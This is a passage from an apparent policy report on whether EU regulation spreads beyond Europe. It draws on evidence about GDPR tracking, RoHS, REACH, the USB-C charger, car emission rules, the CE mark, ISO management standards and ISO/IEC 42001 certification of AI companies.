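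The effect was small and mostly brief. Non-EU sites with no EU audience contacted an average of 15.3 third-party domains before the GDPR and 15.7 afterwards, because the number had long been rising and fell only temporarily. The 2020 version of the paper estimates that sites without an EU audience returned to their earlier level within four months, while those with one would take 22 months. The fall in cookies lasted longer.

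A deeper problem is that nobody knows how these sites would have behaved without the law. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a review of GDPR studies, names the lack of a suitable control group as one of the main difficulties. If the law affected websites everywhere, there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Peukert and colleagues partly addressed this by looking for a similar change on the same date a year earlier. They found a rise of 0.7% for sites with an EU audience and a fall of 0.2% for the rest, so the drop in 2018 was probably not seasonal.

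The main data came from visits made from California, so they could not show whether Europeans received a different version of the same page. A smaller dataset covered 775 sites, recorded from the browsers of people in Europe and the United States. The number of outside companies that these sites contacted fell by almost 17% for both groups. This suggests that when websites removed a tracking company in 2018, they generally removed it for everyone.

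### The Brussels shield

By 2025, the same websites treated visitors from different countries very differently. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited 525 of the world's most popular sites from servers in ten countries: Germany, Spain, Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea and the United States (California). They stayed on each page for 60 seconds without clicking anything. Of the 525 sites, 420 loaded properly in all ten countries.

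These sites made an average of 4.8 connections to tracking companies when visited from Germany and Spain, 50.5% fewer than the 9.7 they made when visited from the other eight countries. The same pages made an average of 11.7 connections when opened in California and 4.2 when opened in Germany.

Yu and colleagues also recorded where the sites showed a cookie banner, which they defined as any visible notice about data collection. Of the 420 sites, 119 (28%) showed one in all ten countries, 97 showed none anywhere, and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. They see a moderate Brussels Effect in the sites that showed banners everywhere, but conclude that EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield" that protects people inside the EU from tracking but does little for anyone else.

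Even the 28% may be too high as a measure of voluntary adoption. All ten countries have privacy laws, which generally require websites to give visitors some notice, so a site may show a banner in Brazil to comply with Brazilian law. A site could also show the same banner in two places and track visitors much more in one of them. On 36 of the sites, the researchers compared accepting the banner with ignoring it. In Germany, ignoring it reduced tracking connections by 48.5%, because European law requires consent before tracking starts. In California, where sites may track people until they object, ignoring it reduced them by only 21.1%.

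These results are consistent with the finding that websites outside the EU cut some connections in 2018. Peukert and colleagues measured a change over a few months on a very large number of sites, many of them small, and found larger changes among the less popular ones. Yu and colleagues measured the level of tracking on the web's largest sites almost seven years later. A small website may drop an advertising company for everyone because it has no way to treat visitors differently, while a large one can afford to do so.

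### Similar laws, different enforcement

About 73% of the 420 sites showed banners in Germany and Spain, but between 37% and 46% did so in each of the other eight countries. Those eight include Brazil, India and South Korea, whose laws, like the EU's, require websites to ask before they track people. Similar wording in the law was therefore not enough to make popular websites behave there as they do in Europe.

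Yu and colleagues think enforcement explains much of the difference. By March 2026, EU authorities had issued companies 833 fines, totalling about €3 billion, for processing data without a sufficient legal ground. Brazil modelled its law closely on the GDPR, but its regulator has mostly punished data breaches rather than tracking. India had not yet started enforcing its 2023 law.

The gap is wider among local websites. Of the popular sites with South Korean addresses, 75.9% connected to at least one tracking company, but only 1.8% displayed a banner. Yu and colleagues nevertheless rate enforcement in South Korea as medium, because its regulator has pursued a few large cases, including one that cost Meta, Facebook's parent company, about $15 million. Occasional penalties for famous companies may have little effect on thousands of ordinary websites.

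With only ten countries, the study cannot separate the effect of enforcement from other differences between them, and the researchers say they found correlations, not causes. But the comparison is a useful check on claims about de jure diffusion, because even after a government copies an EU law, the same website may treat that country's citizens much less carefully than it treats Germans.

### How real was compliance inside the EU?

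Extending European practice to Texas would not have helped Texans much if European websites were themselves ignoring the GDPR. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) examined archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries for a button to reject tracking, since consent is not freely given if people can only accept. Among the 2,479 sites that had a detectable banner throughout the period, 2.94% offered both choices in September 2018 and 30.66% did six years later.

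The percentages are uncertain. Archived pages often load incompletely, and a manual check showed that the researchers' software found only about half of the banners. It also missed about a third of the banners that lacked a reject button, so true compliance may have been even lower. The upward trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves because the same method produced every figure.

Compliance was higher in countries where regulators gave it more attention. The share of cookie banners with a reject option was higher where the regulator had published guidance (a correlation of 0.62) and where it had brought more cases (0.42). At the end of 2021, the French regulator penalised Google and Meta because their banners made refusing cookies harder than accepting them. By March 2022, 16% more French websites had added a reject option, and Google later changed its banner across the EU.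 An earlier French recommendation on cookies, without a penalty, had produced no similar increase.

Campaigners also put pressure on websites. In May 2021 the campaign group noyb sent complaints to 500 websites that used banners from OneTrust, a privacy software company, and by August 42% had corrected the problems. Slovakia reached 43% by 2024 although the researchers found no guidance or cookie cases there, possibly because websites responded to events in neighbouring countries.

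This changes what the American studies can show, because a firm that gave Americans exactly what it gave Europeans in late 2018 would usually have given them a banner with no way to refuse. European practice improved after 2021 under penalties and complaints that no American website faced for its treatment of Americans. A firm that had voluntarily matched European standards in 2018 would have had to decide several more times whether to keep up.

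### Rules that software can apply by location

Websites can now buy software that helps them treat visitors differently depending on their location. OneTrust and its competitors sell products that display a consent banner and record the visitor's choice. According to Dimova and colleagues, the share of European websites using such products rose from 11.6% in 2018 to 40.3% in 2024. When Yu and colleagues visited the most popular sites from the ten countries in their study, 23.6% of the visits triggered a connection to a OneTrust address whose name indicates that it looks up the visitor's location. Compliance software makes it cheaper for firms to obey European law in Europe, which can also make it cheaper for them to limit their compliance to European visitors.

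A firm can easily limit the right of erasure to Europeans by asking where a person lives before granting the request. Frankenreiter expected changes to a website's structure, such as the removal of an outside company's code, to be harder to limit to Europeans. This fits what happened in 2018, when tracking fell by about as much for Americans as for Europeans. By 2025, however, large websites were also switching trackers on and off by country, because someone had found it worthwhile to remove the technical obstacle that had protected Americans.

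Experience with the GDPR suggests that voluntary adoption abroad will be modest for any AI rule that a developer can limit to the regulating jurisdiction by checking a visitor's location, such as a duty to display a notice or offer an opt-out. About one in fifteen popular American websites promised Americans most of what the GDPR requires, and just over a quarter of the world's most popular sites showed a banner everywhere. The firms that went further than the law required tended to be very large, have staff in Europe, or sell something customers wanted kept private.

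## Which product rules changed goods sold in other countries, and which did not?

Rules about physical goods should spread further than rules about websites, at least where a second version is expensive to make. A phone maker has to choose its solder before it knows where each phone will be sold, whereas a website can load different code for visitors in Munich and Dallas. Most of the well-known cases fit this prediction. But in some of them other countries soon passed similar laws, and in others nobody has measured how much changed outside the EU.

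### Lead in electronics

Since 1 July 2006, an EU directive on the Restriction of Hazardous Substances, or RoHS, has limited lead, mercury, cadmium and other substances in electrical equipment sold in the EU. The directive originally covered six substances and now covers ten (European Commission, 2023).

Removing lead meant changing how factories worked. For decades, manufacturers had attached components to circuit boards with a tin-lead solder (63% tin, 37% lead) that melts at only 183°C. In *Getting the Lead Out of Electronics* (Black, 2005), a metallurgist said that the industry had designed its whole infrastructure around lead's melting point and physical properties. An assembler that wanted to keep using lead solder in products for American customers would have needed separate production runs and two stocks of parts.

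The EU's RoHS directive applies only to firms that offer electronics for sale in the EU, but the National Law Review's *Monitoring EU Electronics Supply Chain under RoHS (Restriction of Hazardous Substances Directive)* notes that its supply-chain requirements reach manufacturers around the world. A laptop complies only if all its parts do, so a brand that sells in Europe demands compliant parts from its suppliers, and they demand the same from theirs. EU law does not bind a Malaysian connector maker that sells only to a Malaysian assembler, but the connector maker complies because the assembler would otherwise reject its parts.

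Surveys of firms in Malaysia and Vietnam show this pressure. *Impact of Chemical-related PRERs on Firms in Malaysia* (Michida and Nabeshima, 2013) reports answers from 369 firms in Penang, a manufacturing centre, about RoHS and REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. To meet such rules, 44% had changed their materials, while only 2% had changed the markets they sold to. Avoiding rejection by customers was a motive for 45%. IDE-JETRO's *Impact of Chemical-related PRERs on Firms in Vietnam* reports a similar survey, in which a quarter of firms had acted on customers' demands and 12% on their own initiative.

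*Effects of RoHS and REACH regulations on firm-level production and export* (Otsuki, Honda and colleagues, 2015) found that 81% of the Malaysian firms and 88% of the Vietnamese firms it studied complied with RoHS by 2011. Firms in global supply chains were more likely to comply, even if they did not export themselves.

But a firm can use compliant materials for its European customers and other materials for everyone else. In Penang, 28% of firms said their materials depended on the market. Cost is a likely reason. Otsuki and colleagues estimate that complying with RoHS required extra spending on labour and capital equal to around 57% of variable costs. Even if the true figure is much lower, a supplier with many customers outside the regulated markets could save a lot by keeping a cheaper version for them.

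Evidence on the finished goods is thinner. *Impact of technological innovation and regulation development on e-waste toxicity* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measured the metals in 36 mobile phones made between 2002 and 2013. Lead content fell significantly in 2006, the year RoHS took effect. This is consistent with the big brands having redesigned their phones for every market, but the sample has only about three phones per year, and the study did not compare versions of the same model from different countries. A BlackBerry from 2011 and an iPhone 5 from 2012 still released more lead than the American test for hazardous waste allows.

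### Did copied laws do the work?

Asian governments soon wrote their own versions of RoHS. *Impact of Product-related Environmental Regulations (PRERs) on Policies in Asia* (Michida, 2013) lists versions in Japan (July 2006), China (March 2007), South Korea (January 2008), Thailand (February 2009) and Vietnam (December 2012). A phone maker that sells lead-free phones in Shanghai today may therefore just be obeying Chinese law.

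Vietnam's own rules can't explain why most of the surveyed firms there complied, because they did so before those rules took effect. Many of the copies are also narrower than the original. According to the British Retail Consortium, a trade association, Japan's rules cover mainly selected household appliances and IT equipment. California's mostly cover lighting and electronic displays, so a company that sells a lead-free router there is probably doing more than the state requires. Some countries only require manufacturers to label the restricted substances, not limit them, according to UL Solutions, a testing company.

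The laws and the supply chain also influenced each other. Japan and Thailand introduced their standards partly to help exporters by increasing the supply of compliant parts and giving firms guidance. China and South Korea wanted to keep non-compliant products out. Pressure from customers best explains why Asian suppliers first changed their materials, and the later laws gave them less reason to change back.

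### Chemicals

REACH, which took effect in 2007, has a similar reputation but less evidence behind it. It requires firms to register chemicals with an EU agency and regulates substances of serious concern in products of all kinds. In 2006, the American trade magazine *Chemical Processing* called EU standards "default global standards", referring to RoHS and similar directives. *EU's e-waste rules affect global market* (2007) reported a prediction by the political scientists Henrik Selin and Stacy VanDeveer that REACH and two e-waste rules would have effects far beyond Europe.

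Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that REACH had a strong de facto effect because the chemicals industry is highly international, but they did not measure that effect. They also note that China modeled its own law on REACH. In the Asian data, 70% of the Malaysian firms and 87% of the Vietnamese firms complied with REACH by 2011. At least 70% of the firms in each country were exporters, so much of this compliance may have been for exports to Europe.

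As with the AI Act, the effect on customers abroad also depends on which duties a firm extends to other countries. A paint maker that replaces a dangerous ingredient in a formula it sells everywhere protects its customers in Texas, but filing safety data with the European agency changes nothing for them.

### The common charger

The clearest recent example of a rule that changed goods sold in other countries is the EU's 2022 directive requiring phones and other small devices to have a USB-C charging port. Apple, which had used its own Lightning connector on iPhones since 2012, switched to USB-C worldwide with the iPhone 15 in September 2023, more than a year before the EU's deadline.

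Cost can explain the switch in the United States, where no law required it. The port affects the phone's case, internal parts and accessories, so Apple would have had to design, build and stock two kinds of iPhone to keep the old port there. American customers also had little reason to reject a connector that many of their other devices already used.

It is unclear how much the directive mattered, because Apple had already put USB-C ports on its laptops and most of its iPads and might have changed the iPhone eventually. *Global Policy Spillovers* (Ito, Sallee and Smith, 2026) cites the iPhone as an example of a rule changing a product worldwide, but does not test what Apple would have done without the directive.

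### Cars that improved by a third as much

The strongest evidence that a policy in one country can change products in another comes from a study of cars. In 2009 Japan began paying buyers of new cars about $700 to $1,500 if the model beat a fuel-economy target for its weight. This subsidy gave carmakers a choice similar to the one they face under a rule. They could improve a model only for Japan or also improve the version they sold abroad.

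The researchers compared two groups of cars that Japanese companies sold in the United States between 2003 and 2019: models also sold in Japan and models that were not. Fuel economy in the two groups had followed similar trends before the subsidy. Afterwards, the models also sold in Japan improved by 8.65% more than the others, although Japan paid American buyers nothing. American carmakers, which sell very few cars in Japan, showed no such effect. The United States tightened its own fuel-economy law during this period, but the researchers argue that Japanese companies already met it comfortably and that the change would have affected both groups.

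The gain was larger for models that a company built mostly in one place, and for models whose Japanese and American versions already had similar fuel economy. The cost theory predicts this, since separating the versions would have been most expensive for those cars.

In Japan, the same models improved by 25.2%, about three times as much. A company whose product has thousands of parts can therefore share some improvements across markets and keep others for the market that rewards them, so it isn't limited to making either one version or two. Even a partial spread can matter a great deal. Ito and colleagues estimate that the subsidy cut carbon dioxide emissions more in the United States than in Japan, because Americans bought more of the affected cars and drove each one over three times as far.

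### Emission laws in developing countries

The best evidence on exhaust pollution, such as nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide, concerns what governments did. In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, Perkins and Neumayer graded the emission laws of up to 147 developing countries from 0, for limits weaker than Euro 1 (the EU's 1992 standard), to 4, for limits that matched Euro 4 (the 2005 standard). They also measured the value of the cars and car parts each country exported to places with strict standards, and how much foreign investment its car industry had received.

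In 2008, a country one standard deviation higher on the export measure had 90.2% higher odds of having a law one step stricter, enough to raise a 50% chance of the stricter law to about 66%. For foreign investment, the odds were 44.7% higher. Both estimates account for national income and the number of cars on the road.

Only the result for exports held up under stricter tests. The link with investment was no longer statistically significant once the researchers also controlled for each economy's general openness. It also didn't appear when they tracked the same countries from 1993 to 2008, though the investment data for those years had many gaps. Trade therefore seems to have helped spread emission laws, but the evidence that investment did so is weak.

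Firms did not usually go far beyond what these laws required. Perkins and Neumayer explain that a car meeting Euro 3 costs more to build than one meeting Euro 1, so a company that sold it where the law required only Euro 1 could lose customers to cheaper rivals. Advanced engines also need cleaner fuel, which refineries in many countries did not supply until a government made them. In *Environmental regulation and the cross-border diffusion of new technology*, Dechezleprêtre, Neumayer and Perkins (2015) found that when a country tightened its standard by one step, the inflow of foreign patents for emission-control technology rose by around 14%. Patents do not show that equipment was installed, but the increase suggests that companies take clean technology more readily to countries that require it.

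Carmakers also sold dirtier cars where the law allowed it. A multinational often uses the same basic engine in several countries, so a country with Euro 1 rules may get a cleaner engine designed for a Euro 3 market. The catalytic converter removes pollutants after the exhaust leaves the engine, and carmakers generally fitted one that matched each country's rules, because the more effective converters cost considerably more.

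### Rules that stayed at home

Apple responded differently to another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors and users. In March 2024, to comply with the act, Apple began letting iPhone users in the EU install apps from rival app stores. It did not offer this to users in the United States.

Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted in 2022 that much of the Act would not spread strongly through companies' own choices, because of what separate versions would cost. iPhones in both places run the same operating system, so Apple only had to decide which users could install rival app stores. Allowing those stores everywhere would have put at risk Apple's commission on sales through its own store. With the charger, by contrast, a second version would have been expensive and a single version cost Apple little. Apple's general attitude to EU regulation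 cannot explain the difference. Neither can its reputation, since American customers could easily see that Europeans had an option they lacked.

Some rules do not spread because too few companies sell both inside and outside the regulating jurisdiction. Siegmann and Anderljung contrast chemicals with metals, where most firms sell within one region, and argue that EU metal rules had no Brussels Effect for this reason. They discuss the case only briefly, but the reasoning is sound, because a company that sells in one region never has to decide whether to make a second version for another.

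Their example of Australian wine is less convincing. The two researchers count it as a de facto effect because Australian winemakers follow EU rules that are stricter than Australia's. But those rules are compulsory for wine exported to the EU, so the example counts only if the winemakers also follow them for wine sold in Australia.

### What a CE mark means

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems use the EU's 1985 method for regulating product safety, the one behind the CE mark on toys, machines and electronics. The law sets safety goals and lets manufacturers decide how to reach them. European standards bodies publish detailed technical standards that manufacturers may follow, and most do. The manufacturer then carries out the conformity assessment, keeps documents showing that the product complies, signs a declaration and adds the mark.

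For many products, nobody outside the company checks any of this before sale. National authorities can ask for the documents later and remove a product that fails. More dangerous products need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved.

The AI Act follows the same pattern. Providers of hiring software assess their own systems, but a notified body must assess some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, for instance when the provider has not followed official standards. If the AI is part of a product that already needs an outside assessment, such as many medical devices, the assessor also checks the AI requirements.

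A buyer outside Europe can infer from the mark that the manufacturer claims to meet the EU rules that apply to the product. The mark is not a government approval or a quality rating, and often no outsider has tested the product. It is also less reliable outside the EU, because the EU's product rules do not cover exports and European inspectors do not check goods sold abroad. Suppose Larkfield, the invented maker of hiring software, prints the mark in its American brochure in 2028. An employer in Cleveland should ask whether the software is the version Larkfield assessed for Germany or a cheaper one without the override screen.

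The CE mark can still affect what people buy. Siegmann and Anderljung attribute its good reputation in New Zealand to the lack of a national safety mark and to consumers' lower trust in the Asian imports that dominate the market. But New Zealand has also written the EU's CE standards into its national law, so legislation accounts for some of the marked goods in its shops.

### Where the two groups divide

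A product rule is more likely to spread if it affects something that all versions of the product share. Manufacturers choose solder, charging ports and engines before they divide their output between markets, so making a separate version requires splitting the design early. A catalytic converter or an app-store setting can differ without much change to the rest of the product. Whether a product is physical is a poor guide to whether a rule will spread. Catalytic converters are hardware, for example, and carmakers still varied them by country.

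High variable costs can outweigh this, which would explain why some Penang suppliers kept two sets of materials even though RoHS affected the basic design of electronics. Where compliance stayed expensive, as with exhaust emissions, the products most people could buy usually didn't change until a local law required it.

To affect firms with no European customers of their own, the rule also has to concern something their buyers can check. A laboratory can measure the lead in a connector. Michida and Nabeshima report that customers had rejected products from 9% of the surveyed firms in Penang, and from 18% of the foreign-owned ones, over improper use of chemicals. A supplier that ignored RoHS therefore risked losing orders, even though no European regulator could fine it. But a buyer cannot find out by testing a connector whether the supplier managed its risks carefully.

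## How did ISO management standards reach firms that no law obliged?

ISO 9001, a quality standard, and ISO 14001, an environmental one, spread around the world largely because buyers asked suppliers for certificates. A buyer that cannot test how carefully a supplier manages its risks can ask for a certificate from an auditor who has checked. Both standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body in Geneva. They are management-system standards, which prescribe how a firm organises its work, not what its products must achieve. ISO now has a similar standard for AI.

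### What a certificate covers

To get an ISO 9001 certificate, a firm writes down how it controls each stage of its work, including contracts, design, purchasing, production and inspection, and then shows an auditor that it follows those procedures. Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002) point out in *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* that the certificate does not cover the quality of the finished product.

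ISO 14001, which dates from 1996, applies the same method to a firm's effects on the environment. According to *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (2013), a firm needs an environmental policy approved by senior managers, measurable targets, regular reviews, staff training and a top manager in charge. It must also obey the environmental laws of the country where it operates, even if the government does not enforce them.

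ISO writes the standards but does not inspect anyone. Certification companies do that, and a national agency checks that they are competent. A certificate typically lasts three years, with further audits in between. In the 1990s, according to Guler and colleagues, getting an ISO 9000 certificate took between nine months and more than two years and cost a firm $187,000 on average. (ISO 9000 is the family of quality standards to which ISO 9001 belongs.)

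A firm seeking certification chooses and pays its certifier. *Audit fees and auditor independence* (Dogui, Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria, 2014) notes that ISO's own rules for certifiers treat this as a "potential threat to impartiality". Most of the 36 professionals interviewed about ISO 14001 for the paper defended the arrangement, arguing, for instance, that auditors take no part in negotiating the fee. But the interviews showed that auditors often adapt their behaviour to a client's size and economic situation.

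GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, covering 2.3 million sites, and 676,232 for ISO 14001, covering 1.2 million. Much of the increase from the 837,978 ISO 9001 certificates it gives for 2023 probably reflects changes in reporting, since a standard nearly forty years old is unlikely to have grown by three quarters in a year. ISO (2017) explained in an earlier survey that the totals fluctuate with the number of certifiers that report. The same caution applies to the newer edition announced in Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), which covers certificates valid at the end of 2025.

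### From Europe to the rest of the world

ISO 9000 grew out of a 1979 British standard that already had about 6,000 certificates in Britain when the first ISO 9000 certificates appeared in 1987. European law then helped ISO 9000 spread. While preparing its single market, the EU made ISO 9000 part of its system for checking products, and some directives required firms to have a certified quality system, so the standard was not entirely voluntary for many European firms.

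Most of the later growth happened in countries where EU law did not apply. Guler and colleagues give these numbers of ISO 9000 certificates:

| Country | September 1993 | December 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 28,096 | 58,963 |
| Germany | 1,534 | 24,055 |
| United States | 2,059 | 24,987 |
| China | 35 | 8,245 |
| Brazil | 113 | 3,712 |
| India | 73 | 3,344 |
| World | 46,571 | 271,847 |

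The researchers compared 85 countries over these years to find out why certificates spread faster in some than in others. Numbers rose more where government spending and investment by foreign companies were larger relative to the economy. Governments and foreign companies are both large customers that can set conditions for their suppliers. Many government agencies had begun to demand certificates from contractors, and in a 1991 survey of large firms in five European countries, more than half required them from suppliers.

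Trade mattered too. For each country *i*, the researchers calculated

Σ *C<sub>j</sub>* × *s<sub>ij</sub>*²

where *C<sub>j</sub>* is the number of certificates in country *j* the year before, *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of country *i*'s trade that it does with *j*, and the sum runs over all its trading partners. Squaring the share gives extra weight to close partners. If a partner has 10,000 certificates and accounts for 40% of a country's trade, it adds 1,600 to the total, but if it accounts for only 10%, it adds 100. In the study's full model, a 10% increase in this measure went with about 7% more certificates a year later. A 10% increase in foreign investment relative to GDP went with about 4% more.

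Certificates also increased faster in countries that traded in the same kinds of goods as countries with many certificates, even if their customers were elsewhere. This effect was smaller, but it fits the idea that firms copy foreign competitors to avoid losing orders.

EU membership made no clear difference. EU policy may still have mattered, because the data start in 1993, when many European firms already had certificates. Guler and colleagues also stress that they counted certificates and did not observe whether firms changed how they worked.

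National totals cannot show who asked whom for a certificate, so Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, surveyed more than 5,000 firms in nine countries to test a common account of how the standard spread. According to that account, European firms adopted it first and then required it of their suppliers, including those abroad. It then spread within the suppliers' countries to firms that did not export to Europe. The survey results were consistent with this process explaining part of the standard's worldwide spread.

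### From a contract clause to the supplier's suppliers

Suppose a carmaker in Stuttgart buys brakes from a company in São Paulo. Sending its own inspectors to every supplier would be expensive, so the carmaker adds a contract clause requiring the supplier to hold an ISO 9001 certificate by next year and keep it. No law requires the brake maker to agree, but it would lose the order if it refused. Once certified, it can show the same certificate to customers in Detroit and Nagoya, which is cheaper than receiving a different inspector from each of them.

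The standard covers purchasing, so the auditor asks how the brake maker knows the metal castings it buys are sound. The brake maker could test every delivery, but it may be easier to ask the foundry for a certificate too. The foundry's local competitors then have a reason to get certified because they want to bid for the same orders, so the carmaker's clause affects firms the carmaker has never heard of.

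Parts of this chain are well documented. *Signaling Environmental Stewardship* reports that General Motors, Ford and BMW require their overseas suppliers to have ISO 14001 certificates. It also cites a study of Japanese facilities in which certified ones were 40% more likely to assess their suppliers' environmental performance and 50% more likely to require specific environmental practices from them.

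Buyers can also relax their demands for certification. Guler and colleagues mention multinationals that proposed in the late 1990s that suppliers report their own compliance with ISO 9000 instead of getting a certificate. Hewlett-Packard, Motorola and Xerox assessed suppliers themselves, using criteria based on the standard.

Suppliers in countries where few firms have certificates may struggle to meet such a clause. *International Standards and International Trade*, a study of ISO 9000, found that the standard increased trade between countries by signalling quality and giving firms a common language. But countries with many certificates, mostly European ones, benefited most, and the cost of compliance made the standard a trade barrier for countries with few.

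### Environmental certificates and foreign customers

A customer has less reason to ask about a supplier's pollution than about its quality control, because pollution doesn't make the supplier's parts fail. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is therefore a harder test of whether buyers can spread a norm that mainly protects other people, as many AI safety norms do.

Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, studied 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged firms to adopt ISO 14001 if firms in their country's main export markets had adopted it. Vogel's argument that trade can make environmental laws stricter therefore seems to apply to a voluntary standard too, if customers expect firms to adopt it.

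*Signaling Environmental Stewardship* narrows this finding. In data on 129 countries from 1997 to 2009, demand from export markets increased certification only in countries perceived as highly corrupt. The study's explanation is that foreign customers distrust environmental inspectors in such countries, so an exporter there gains more from a private auditor's approval than one in a country whose authorities customers already trust.

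Not every study agrees that trade was the main route. *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000* used data on 56 countries over nine years and found that ISO 9000 spread mainly between neighbours and trading partners, while the environmental standards spread mainly between neighbours and culturally similar countries. *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?* (Liston-Heyes and Heyes, 2019) combined the results of twenty years of research and found substantial publication bias, meaning that the published results were not representative of all the results. After correcting for this bias, it still found that exporting increased adoption. Foreign customers therefore probably helped to spread ISO 14001, though less than the published studies suggest.

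### A management standard for AI

In December 2023, ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess the risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge.

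Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page says that the standard does not require specific AI controls (measures such as a test or a human check). The standard lists controls, and each company works out which ones its risks call for.

A company also decides how much of its business the certificate covers. According to *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, a page by the audit firm BDO, some companies include all their AI services from the start, while others begin with a few and add more later. Only some include the AI they use internally. A customer therefore has to read a certificate's scope to know what it covers.

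Several of the largest AI companies have certificates:

- AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate in November 2024 for four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A follow-up audit a year later found no problems.
- Google lists its Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app.
- Anthropic has announced a certificate and publishes it on its Trust Center, a website for compliance documents.
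- OpenAI's security page gives its coverage as consumer and business AI products and models, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*.

CEPA also lists Microsoft and IBM. Most of these companies are American, and no law required them to get the certificate, so they adopted the norm voluntarily, at least on paper. It is harder to say whether certification changed their practices, because all of them had security and compliance departments before the standard existed.

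The rules for certifiers came later than the standard itself, ISO/IEC 42001. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published requirements for companies that certify AI management systems. These add AI-specific demands to the general rules for certifiers. By then, AWS had held its certificate for eight months. Britain's national accreditation service did not approve its first certifier for the standard until January 2026.

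Much less is known about whether large buyers demand the certificate. Bright Defense, which has an interest in the answer because it sells compliance services, reports that buyers are starting to require it. But it describes AI vendors as responding with certificates, website updates and assurances to customers, which shows what sellers think their customers want rather than what contracts require. In one of its examples, a Snowflake executive said that AWS's certified services gave the company confidence in its supplier, which is weaker evidence of demand than contract clauses like those General Motors and BMW impose.

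Carmakers also have more bargaining power than most buyers of AI models. A carmaker is usually much larger than its brake supplier and can dictate terms, but most companies that buy access to a leading AI model are much smaller than the developer. Customers are therefore more likely to impose a certificate requirement on a firm like Larkfield, the invented maker of hiring software in Ohio, than on a leading AI developer. If a national bank requires a certificate from all its software suppliers, Larkfield must get one or lose the bank's business. Larkfield could not make the same demand of OpenAI, though it could choose a developer that already has a certificate.

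Larkfield also cannot rely on its suppliers' certificates. If it builds its software on Bedrock, AWS's certificate covers how AWS manages Bedrock but not how Larkfield ranks applicants.

### Does the certificate count under the AI Act?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. That legal advantage comes from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

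The first European standard for the Act covers quality management. CEPA dates its publication to July 2026, and the European Parliament's researchers date it to October. The standard will create a presumption of conformity only once the Commission formally recognises it, which the Commission had not done when CEPA described the process.

The European standard overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, but CEPA stresses that they are not interchangeable. ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management in general, while the European standard addresses particular legal duties. Even after the Commission recognises the European standard, a provider will still have to meet the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight.

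CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, the ISO one as a credential that customers recognise worldwide and the European one for its legal value in Europe. Large companies can afford both, but small ones may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors. Larkfield might follow the European standard for its German customers and show American ones the ISO certificate. The certificate would give the Americans evidence that Larkfield has a system for managing risk, but no assurance that it applies the Act's duties to the software they use.

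### A process without a level of safety

In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Peter Cihon argued for spreading AI norms through international standards. He said that bodies such as ISO can get experts from many countries to agree on a standard and then distribute it worldwide, and that other institutions can enforce it even though it is nominally voluntary. He pointed to security standards that had spread to nearly 160 countries, and to firms that had spent considerable sums to meet environmental ones. But he warned that the AI standards then being written might neglect safety in fundamental research, partly because leading AI laboratories were not taking part.

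The history of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 supports Cihon's claim about reach, but it does not answer the objection that a process standard sets no level of safety. Larkfield might decide to retrain its model whenever older applicants are 5% less likely to reach an interview, while a competitor tolerates a gap of 30%. Both could pass an audit if they have assessed the risk, recorded their decision and monitored the results. Similarly, ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify how much help a model may give someone who wants to produce a dangerous pathogen. The developer has to set that limit, as it does in its frontier safety framework.

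This openness also helps such standards spread. A foundry and a hospital can both follow ISO 9001 because it prescribes no particular result. A numerical limit for AI, by contrast, would need measurements on which experts often disagree. A buyer that wants a particular level of performance can add it to the contract. Carmakers routinely specify how a brake must perform and test it, and they use the certificate only as evidence that later brakes will match the one tested. An employer that buys hiring software often has no such test, so it may take the certificate as proof that the software ranks applicants fairly, which the auditor never measured.

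## When does adoption change what a firm does?

The number of ISO certificates shows how far a standard has spread, but not whether certified firms work differently. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing factories that joined a voluntary programme with those that did not, and once by running an experiment on auditors. Most of this evidence concerns pollution, which governments have measured for decades.

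### Two kinds of decoupling

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that many organisations set up formal structures because society expects them, whether or not the structures help with the work. A company with an ethics office looks responsible to investors and officials, which can bring in money and help the company survive even if the office changes nothing. If the formal rules would hinder the work, managers can keep them on paper and let the work go on as before.

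*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes this gap between policy and practice from a gap between practice and results. A chemical plant that has a written plan for preventing leaks but never inspects its valves is an example of the first. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) gives an example of the second from Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry. One of the programme's codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not say by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices, without reducing the fumes its neighbours breathed.

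Stricter inspection can narrow the first gap but widen the second. Inspectors work fastest with uniform rules they can tick off, but a uniform rule may suit some factories badly, and managers who must follow it exactly have less freedom to try something better.

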